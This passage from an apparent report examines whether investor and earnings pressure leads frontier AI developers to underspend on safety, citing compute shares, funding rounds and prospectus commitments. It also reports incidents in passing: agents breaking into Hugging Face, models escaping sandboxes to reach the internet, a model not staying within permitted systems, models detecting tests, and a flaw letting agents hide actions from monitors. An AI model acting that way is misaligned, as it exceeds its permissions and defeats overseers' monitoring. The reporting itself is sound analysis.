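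| Staff | Whether safety staff get enough computing power and can hold up a release |
| Computing power | Work that depends more on people than on chips |
| Testing time | How thorough the tests are, since automated tests take less time |
| Published research | Unpublished work, and the difference between a cheap paper and an expensive one |
| Outside assessments | Anything the assessors could not examine, and later changes |
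| Delays accepted | Whether the company had other reasons to wait |

### Anthropic's figures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. This is the most useful figure so far. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what the company counted as safety work.

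The safety share was 6 per cent for the company's research as a whole and 12 per cent for the part that AI agents carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the company's share as somewhere between 6 and 12 per cent, but the higher figure applies only to the agents' research.

Anthropic considers its figures conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic also said some safety research relies more on people than on computing power. However, Anthropic classified the work itself, and the figures cover a single week, which may not be typical.

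Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, the amount was about $356 million, excluding salaries. That is 4 per cent of Anthropic's total spending on computing power and about 2 per cent of its revenue, so comparisons between developers depend on what each percentage is measured against.

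A prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public, is a natural place to report safety spending. Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's in September 2026, and it did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear and said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. It also predicted that the market would reward reliable and secure AI systems, as Business Today reported in *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*. If so, some safety work would bring financial returns soon.

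Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware found that the filing describes the company's computing power as a single shared resource and does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to anyone but investors. Companies write prospectuses for people deciding whether to buy shares, so neither criticism reveals much about what Anthropic spends on safety. Mowshowitz's reading, if correct, may be better evidence of what the company thought investors wanted to hear.

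### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date. OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total. If the total grew tenfold, the company could keep its promise with 2 per cent of it.

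OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

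That summer OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the whole company. The 20 per cent could therefore include filters that stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers, which a company would probably pay for anyway. OpenAI does not appear to have accounted publicly for the 20 per cent since then, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met even this broader commitment. The episode is good evidence that one team working on distant risks lost out in the competition for chips, but the reports do not establish whether the chips went to products due that quarter or to the race with Google.

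### Shorter tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test some of OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months to test it. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

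Both accounts could be accurate, because computers can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. Whether managers saw the results before they fixed the launch date is therefore better evidence than how long testing took. If they fixed the date first and nobody had the authority to move it, the tests could not have done much to protect the public, however long they took.

More time does not always make tests more informative. Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that models may detect when they are being tested, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. Running such a test for twice as long might only produce more of the same reassuring answers.

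### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for handling severe risks, but these documents describe thresholds and intentions without giving budgets. No figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 per cent appears to be public for any of the three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing power that these developers, OpenAI and Anthropic use for research, training and serving customers, but the share used for safety has to come from the companies themselves.

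The timing of safety documents is weak evidence of safety effort, because a late document may mean late tests or only slow paperwork. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, which summarises a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

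The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded AI developers on safety in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI and Meta each received a D. The graders relied mostly on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer that did a lot of safety work but published little would have scored badly.

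Reviewers with access to a developer's internal systems can find safety problems that could not be seen from its budget. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

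### Costs accepted in 2026

The best evidence against the claim of short-termism is that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time on their most advanced models in 2026.

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

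In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet.

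OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

Four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. It gave the length of that pause as several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

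Anthropic's largest concession came later, when it delayed work on its next frontier model. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. NDTV had reported in October that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pre-training of a new frontier model, which is probably the same delay.

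### What the delays cost

These reports do not estimate what the delays cost. Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. A rough upper limit on the cost comes from Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz. If the delay set back all of the company's growth by six weeks, revenue in a quarter like that would be about $2.6 billion, or 16 per cent, lower. The true loss is probably much smaller, because existing models and new data centres also bring in customers.

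Postponing training can even help a company in the short run. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, so it may be able to sell them some of the capacity it had planned to use for training. The delay would then raise revenue this quarter and reduce it next year, so a manager with a short horizon would have little reason to resist it.

### Foresight or reaction

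None of the decisions of 2026 clearly combines an early cost with a late benefit, the combination that short-termism discourages.

| Decision | When the cost comes | When the benefit comes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Later, when new models are late | At once, as agents stop breaking into other systems |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | At once, in lost sales | Soon, as customers avoid failures |
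| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Later, when new models are late | At once, as with OpenAI's pauses |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay and staff transfers | Mostly from 2027 | Partly soon, through better security, and partly later, through better alignment |

Three of the four followed security incidents or failed tests. After a break-in, another could follow within weeks and bring lawsuits or lost customers, so even a manager who looked only to the end of the year would have good reason to stop. OpenAI's search for escape routes took less than two weeks and found several. A company with more foresight might have run it before July, although earlier models may have been less able to find the flaws.

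Anthropic's pre-training delay is better evidence of foresight. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay also came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Investors who read the prospectus knew about a delay and still bought shares, though nobody can tell what they would have paid without the delay.

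There are two reasons for caution. First, better protection of the weights keeps rivals from stealing Anthropic's most valuable property, so owners who cared nothing about the public might have approved it. Second, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the delay does not affect the models already on sale. Most of its cost will therefore come later.

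A harder test may come in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress. An extension would be more convincing if Anthropic had published beforehand what progress it required. It would be even more convincing if a developer with no recent incident held back a finished, saleable model to complete work with distant benefits.

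### What would show that spending is too low

These costs show that developers sometimes give up speed for safety, but not whether they spend enough on it. A share such as 6 per cent does not show this either, because whether spending is enough depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose two developers each report devoting 6 per cent of their research computing to safety. Another $10 million spent on safety would save the first developer $30 million in present value and the second $2 million. Only the first is spending less than patient owners would choose.

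Regular figures would at least reveal changes in safety effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. If it does, safety can fall behind even if its share of research stays constant. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's part below half after allowing for the growth in computing power. Anthropic's 12 per cent is mildly reassuring because it means that AI-run research leaned more towards safety than the company's research as a whole.

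*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for producing such figures. Each developer would log all its computing work and publish how it was divided between uses, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result. The percentages in the paper's sample disclosures are invented, so they should not be quoted as data.

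Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, so Anthropic would probably report less than 6 per cent under their rules. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capabilities than too little, because companies could otherwise relabel capabilities work.

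Dean and Larsen think that strong audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to catch a developer that secretly kept most of its chips on capabilities research. But if they mean 6 per cent of all computing power, the error could be as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

Even perfect figures on computing power would not show the value of the safety work a developer decided against. The most informative record would be a list of the safety projects that managers rejected or postponed, including each project's cost, its expected benefit to the company, the discount rate used and the reason for the decision. If some of those projects would have earned at least the owners' cost of capital, that would be direct evidence of short-termism, unless a shortage of cash or skilled staff explained the decision. A director or a regulator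 could ask for this list, but most investors could not.

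## Venture funds and very large private rounds

A large investor in a private developer may be able to ask which safety projects managers turned down. How soon the investor needs its money back partly determines whether it would want more of them funded. Critics who accuse investors of hurrying AI developers are often thinking of venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and have to sell them within a set time. Venture funds own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies that have invested the most in these developers have no such deadline. The size and frequency of the funding rounds may matter more than venture funds' deadlines.

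### The life of a fund

A venture fund normally lasts ten years. Pension funds, endowments and other outside investors promise the money at the start, and the venture firm that manages the fund then has to invest it, sell the stakes and return the proceeds. Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, studied 3,435 North American funds and found that they made about two-thirds of their investments in the first three years. Managers can usually extend a fund by a year or two, but most of the contracts he examined required the investors' consent.

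A venture firm typically earns a yearly fee of 2 per cent of the money committed, plus 20 per cent of the profits above a minimum return. It also raises a new fund every three to five years, often before it has sold most of the companies in the current one. A successful sale or stock market listing helps persuade investors to put money into the next fund, so the firm may want one early even if the current fund has years to run.

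Investors often judge funds by their yearly return, which falls quickly when a sale is late. A tenfold gain works out to 58 per cent a year over five years but only 47 per cent over six. To earn 58 per cent a year for six years, a fund would have to sell its stake for almost 16 times what it paid.

Suppose a company uses the sixth year for safety work that raises the sale price from 10 to 12 times the fund's cost. The yearly return falls to 51 per cent. But if the outside investors' cost of capital is 15 per cent, the present value of the proceeds from each dollar they put in rises from $4.97 to $5.19. A manager who sells after five years to protect the yearly return is being short-termist. If the work added nothing to the sale price, selling after five years would be in the investors' interest.

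### Young firms and ageing funds

Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, tested whether young venture firms take companies public early to build a reputation. In his sample of 433 listings, companies with young venture backers were younger when they listed, and the backers timed the listings to come before or while they raised their next fund. These companies also sold their shares further below the first-day market price, which cost the existing owners money.

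In that study, companies' average age at listing ranged from 4.5 to 8 years, depending on how established the venture firm was, according to *Grandstanding and Venture Capital Firms in Newly Established IPO Markets* (Hibara and Mathew, 2004). Hibara and Mathew found the same pattern in 318 Japanese listings from 2000 to 2002, where the average age was 12.3 years with a young lead investor and 21.6 with an established one. Young venture firms made more use of two new exchanges for small companies, but this did not explain the whole gap.

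Barrot studied which companies funds choose as their deadlines approach. Funds more than three years old chose companies that were, on average, 3.5 years older than those chosen by newer funds. After controlling for other differences, a fund chose companies that were 8 to 16 per cent older in its fourth year than in its first. Patenting grew 17 to 25 per cent more at companies whose backers had three more years left. Part of that difference may arise because younger companies grow faster.

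He found no such effect at funds without a fixed end date, including those that belong to large corporations, so the deadline is a more likely cause than a general tendency of funds to become cautious with age. The effect was also weaker after the stock market had risen strongly, when a fund could expect to sell even a young company quickly.

These studies are about when funds sell and which companies they choose. They do not show that a fund makes a company cut long-term work after investing. Barrot points out that managers who choose older companies late in a fund's life are serving their investors, because the contract requires them to return the money on time. The problem in that case is the contract, which a more patient manager could do little about.

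### Who owns the frontier developers

The table gives examples of the main kinds of investor in four private or recently private developers. Sovereign funds invest for governments, and crossover funds buy shares in both private and listed companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | – | Alphabet |
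| Chip makers | Nvidia | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Sovereign funds and state-backed companies | MGX, Temasek | GIC | Humain, MGX | – |
| Crossover funds | Coatue, T. Rowe Price | Coatue, Altimeter | Fidelity | – |
| Venture firms | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Menlo, Spark, Sequoia | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia |

Three companies accounted for 90 per cent of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which closed in March 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline gives the amounts in Singapore dollars.

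Amazon and Google are also the largest outside shareholders in Anthropic. After its stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The technology newsletter Newcomer reported shortly before the listing that no venture firm owned more than 2 per cent. Anthropic had told investors it wanted to keep them below that level so that none had too much control.

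The 2 per cent limit applies to each firm separately, so fifteen firms with 1.5 per cent each would together own more than a fifth of the company. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists reported stakes of about $17 billion for the investment firm ICONIQ and $14 billion for Menlo Ventures. Funds with stakes that large care about when they can sell, even if none of them could force Anthropic to do anything.

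xAI raised $3 billion of a $20 billion round from Humain, a Saudi AI company, in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It then merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June, so its investors can now sell on the stock market.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the most like an ordinary venture-backed company of the four, but it is also the hardest to square with the idea that venture investors always demand early revenue. The founders said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, and that their business model kept safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors still valued the company at a reported $32 billion by April 2025. They may have been patient, or they may have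 expected to sell their shares at a higher price long before the company had a product.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Cloud companies and chip makers have no ten-year deadline, but they also earn money by selling to the developers they invest in. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity expected to cost more than $20 billion. A supplier gains from large orders soon, whatever happens to the developer's value later.

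Amazon's shares in Anthropic probably matter more to it than its cloud sales to Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud over about ten years. If Amazon kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it would earn $33 billion, while its Anthropic shares were worth at least $135 billion at the listing. An accident that permanently damaged Anthropic would cost Amazon far more than a few months of slow cloud sales would.

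Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers and develop competing ones. Their cloud services handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Even without voting shares, such a supplier could put pressure on a developer by changing the price or supply of computing power. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that these companies' incentives might not fully match its own, but gave no example of one of them opposing safety work.

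### A new round every few months

Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, more than a fivefold increase in eight months. Six months later the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI has raised money every six to twelve months.

| OpenAI round | Amount | Valuation | Leading or largest investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
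| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| November 2026 | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank |

SoftBank provided $30 billion of OpenAI's 2025 round, according to Banker.bg's *OpenAI набра 40 млрд. долара в нов кръг на финансиране* (2025). The $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026 was an early part of the March round, so adding the two would count the $110 billion twice.

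A developer needs fresh evidence of growth for each round. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. It said that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. A developer that makes such a forecast has a strong reason not to delay a product into the following year.

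An invented example shows how a funding date can raise the cost of a delay. A developer wants to raise $30 billion just as it finishes a new model. Investors would value the company at $1 trillion once the model is on sale, but at $800 billion before then, because they cannot tell how well it will sell. If the developer raises the money and then spends two more months on testing, the new investors' shares will be worth $37.2 billion after the release, and the existing owners will have lost the extra $7.2 billion.

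If the model would have brought in $10 billion a year, the two months of lost sales cost only $1.7 billion. The funding round makes the delay more than five times as expensive. Even patient owners would want to avoid the extra loss, but if the company had enough cash, they could do so by postponing the round along with the release.

A director could therefore usefully ask how long the company could go without a new round. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, the $15 billion it raised in November would cover about four months of losses, although it also had money from earlier rounds.

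OpenAI's behaviour that autumn is evidence against a strong effect. It stopped some of its training in September and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra at about the time it was starting to raise money. It later raised less than it had wanted, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes this to a fall in technology shares and worries about spending on data centres. OpenAI stopped the training and shelved the release in response to safety failures, though, so these decisions reveal little about safety work with distant benefits.

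### Commitments that later revenue must cover

Developers use much of the money they raise to secure computing capacity years in advance. OpenAI has said it will spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. Published totals for Anthropic have grown quickly, but they count different things.

| Anthropic's commitments | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing contracts it could not cancel at the end of 2025 |
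| More than $417 billion | All long-term commitments in early 2026 |
| $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners, from a draft prospectus reported in September 2026 |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate in October 2026, including spending that may not happen |
| $895.4 billion | Data-centre commitments through 2045, from the updated prospectus |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the $518 billion and $807 billion figures as interchangeable. A sum due in 2040 puts little pressure on a manager today, so the yearly payments and the right to cancel matter more than the total when judging that pressure.

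About 80 per cent of the $518 billion was payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The largest exception was a deal with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, separates nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum commitments from about $321 billion in signed leases that have not yet begun.

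Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so it would have to rise by more than half just to cover those deals. That would take less than four months at that quarter's growth rate of 45 per cent, but more than a year at 10 per cent a quarter.

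Delaying a model doesn't change a company's fixed payments, so those payments alone are no reason to hurry. But a delay could leave the company short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose at companies with more debt, which suggests that such a shortage could affect safety even under patient owners.

Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. Anthropic may pay Broadcom for leased equipment with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price, which would give it shares worth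 $7.4 billion more than the debt.

Once a company has signed such a contract, even patient owners would consider the penalty when deciding whether to delay. Any short-termism would have come earlier, when managers accepted the revenue conditions to get chips sooner. An investigator should therefore ask whether anyone estimated the cost of a long safety pause before the company signed.

Anthropic does not seem short of money yet. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September 2026, and the listing and a private share sale raised roughly another $105 billion. Together these would pay for the five largest deals for more than two years, even with no revenue. The pressure would grow if sales slowed while new capacity kept arriving.

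### OpenAI's restructuring deadlines

OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds are a useful test of investor short-termism because investors set deadlines for the company to restructure. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and a cap limited investors' profits. Press reports said that investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Under the March 2025 terms, the round could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

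OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before the second deadline. Investors can therefore set a timetable for a major decision at a frontier developer. But they did not get everything they wanted. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still went ahead with its investment.

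The terms are weaker evidence of short horizons than the deadlines suggest. An investor whose profits are capped has no financial interest in anything the company earns beyond the cap, so removing the cap gave investors more reason to care about distant profits. A very patient investor could have made the same demand, although it does raise questions about how OpenAI divides its gains between investors and the public (see the section on founder control and mission-locked governance).

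The terms don't show that the deadlines reduced safety spending, though executives and lawyers who spend months on a restructuring have less time for other matters.

In the 2026 round, Amazon tied its investment more directly to OpenAI's work. It will provide $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI lists on the stock market or reaches artificial general intelligence. The second condition rewards faster progress in capabilities, and none of the reported conditions depends on a safety result. OpenAI still postponed its listing in 2026, which suggests that the money was not enough to force it to list.

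### When investors compete for a place

The main reply to worries about investor pressure is that leading developers have had more offers of money than they needed. A company in that position can turn away impatient investors and refuse terms it dislikes. Anthropic's 2 per cent limit is an example. Newcomer also reports that venture firms had declined to back the company for years because they disliked its unusual structure and emphasis on safety. The firms that invested later knew about both.

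This reply is convincing for periods of high demand, and it fits Barrot's finding that fund deadlines matter less after the market has risen. But a company can use its bargaining power to get a higher price instead of more freedom to delay. To judge which it chose, an outsider would need to see what it asked for and gave up in the negotiations.

Demand can also fall quickly. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October 2026 to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion a month later. Anthropic's listing still succeeded, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold above their initial price range. If the listing had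 failed, Anthropic would still have owed its suppliers the same payments and would have had to negotiate with whichever investors remained.

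## Quarterly earnings pressure on listed companies

A listed developer publishes results every three months and its share price reacts within minutes, while a private one can choose when to ask investors for money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have reported quarterly for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

### How the pressure works

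Before each quarterly report, analysts at banks and research firms forecast the company's revenue and profit, and investors treat the average forecast as the figure to beat. Many companies also issue their own forecasts, called guidance, for the coming quarter or year. A company that forecasts revenue of $50 billion and reports $49 billion has missed its target, even if its revenue grew by 30 per cent.

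When a company misses its earnings forecast, its share price can fall by far more than the shortfall. Suppose a company earns 2 cents a share less than forecast in one quarter. If investors think this won't happen again, the shares should lose about 2 cents. If they expect the same shortfall every quarter, or 8 cents a year, and pay 25 times yearly earnings, the shares should lose $2. Investors also know that managers can usually cut enough spending to add a cent or two to earnings per share, so a narrow miss may suggest that nothing was left to cut. *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns* (Skinner and Sloan, 2002) found that fast-growing companies' shares react much more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones.

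Executives lose money when the share price falls because they receive much of their pay in shares, although these usually vest over several years. Microsoft also bases part of its executives' yearly bonuses on revenue and operating profit. Pay can also encourage safety. After hackers broke into Microsoft's systems, the company said in 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual part of its top executives' bonuses.

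Microsoft, Amazon and Meta set themselves targets by forecasting their revenue for the next quarter. Google's founders refused to give earnings guidance when they listed the company in 2004, and Alphabet still forecasts neither revenue nor profit, though it says how much it plans to invest each year.

Cutting a safety team would do little to help Alphabet meet a profit forecast. Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so one cent a share is roughly $120 million after tax. A team costing $200 million a year would reduce quarterly earnings by about a third of a cent a share. Earnings pressure at a company this size is more likely to affect release dates, because a late model can slow the growth of a whole cloud business.

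Safety spending is much larger relative to earnings at Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Mint, about twice the estimated $356 million cost of its safety computing. A manager who wanted to report a profit could make up a good part of the loss by cutting that spending.

### What investors rewarded in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of the increase was for AI. The table shows some of the largest share-price reactions to their results and plans.

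| Date | Company and news | Change in shares | What the reaction rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Alphabet plans to invest $75 billion; cloud sales miss forecasts | –7% | Lower spending or faster sales |
| 1 August 2025 | Amazon's cloud business grows more slowly than its rivals' | –8% | Faster sales |
| 30 October 2025 | Meta expects much faster growth in spending in 2026 | –11% | Lower spending |
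| 31 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud growth speeds up; it raises its spending plan | +10% | Spending that brings quick sales |
| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft reports record spending and slightly slower cloud growth | –10% | Lower spending or faster sales |
| 29 January 2026 | Meta plans to invest $115–135 billion and forecasts strong sales | +10% | Spending that brings quick sales |
| 6 February 2026 | Amazon plans to invest about $200 billion | –6% | Lower spending |

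Each report also contained other news, such as the tax charge of almost $16 billion in Meta's October results. Even so, it is fairly clear that investors accepted huge budgets when sales were already growing quickly and objected when the pay-off looked distant or uncertain. That could be short-termism, or a sensible doubt about whether the data centres will ever earn back their cost.

Meta and Alphabet kept raising their spending plans despite falls in their share prices. Three months after its shares fell 11 per cent, Meta announced a still larger budget. Alphabet raised its plan for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion in July, and its shares fell again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026). Managers who can ignore price falls of this size could presumably also defend a far smaller safety budget.

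Spending on data centres is a poor guide to how managers treat safety, because investors can see data centres and their cost reduces profits gradually, while the cost of a containment team reduces profits immediately. Investors' objections to high spending and to slow sales also affect safety work differently. An investor who objects to high spending may slow the AI race a little by limiting chip purchases, while one who objects to slow sales makes it more expensive to hold back a model.

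Stein argued that managers watch the current share price more closely when they need to sell new shares. This may now apply to Meta, which in October 2026 was aiming to raise up to $95 billion in its largest-ever equity sale, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

### From the Bard demonstration to the Muse delay

On 8 February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 per cent, wiping out about $100 billion of market value, after an advertisement for its new chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before. Investors may have been punishing the error, which would give companies a reason to test more, or they may have concluded that Google was behind, which would give companies a reason to rush.

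Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later. Grant and Weise (2023) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The fall in the share price may have caused the company to overrule them, but this is an inference, and fear of Microsoft would explain the decision just as well.

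The same article contains rare documentary evidence of motive, an internal email in which Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He reasoned that the first company to introduce a product could become the long-term winner just by starting first. Because he justified haste by its long-term benefit, the email is better evidence for racing as the cause than for quarterly pressure.

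Microsoft tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft initially denied this but later confirmed it. No published document links the test to a financial target.

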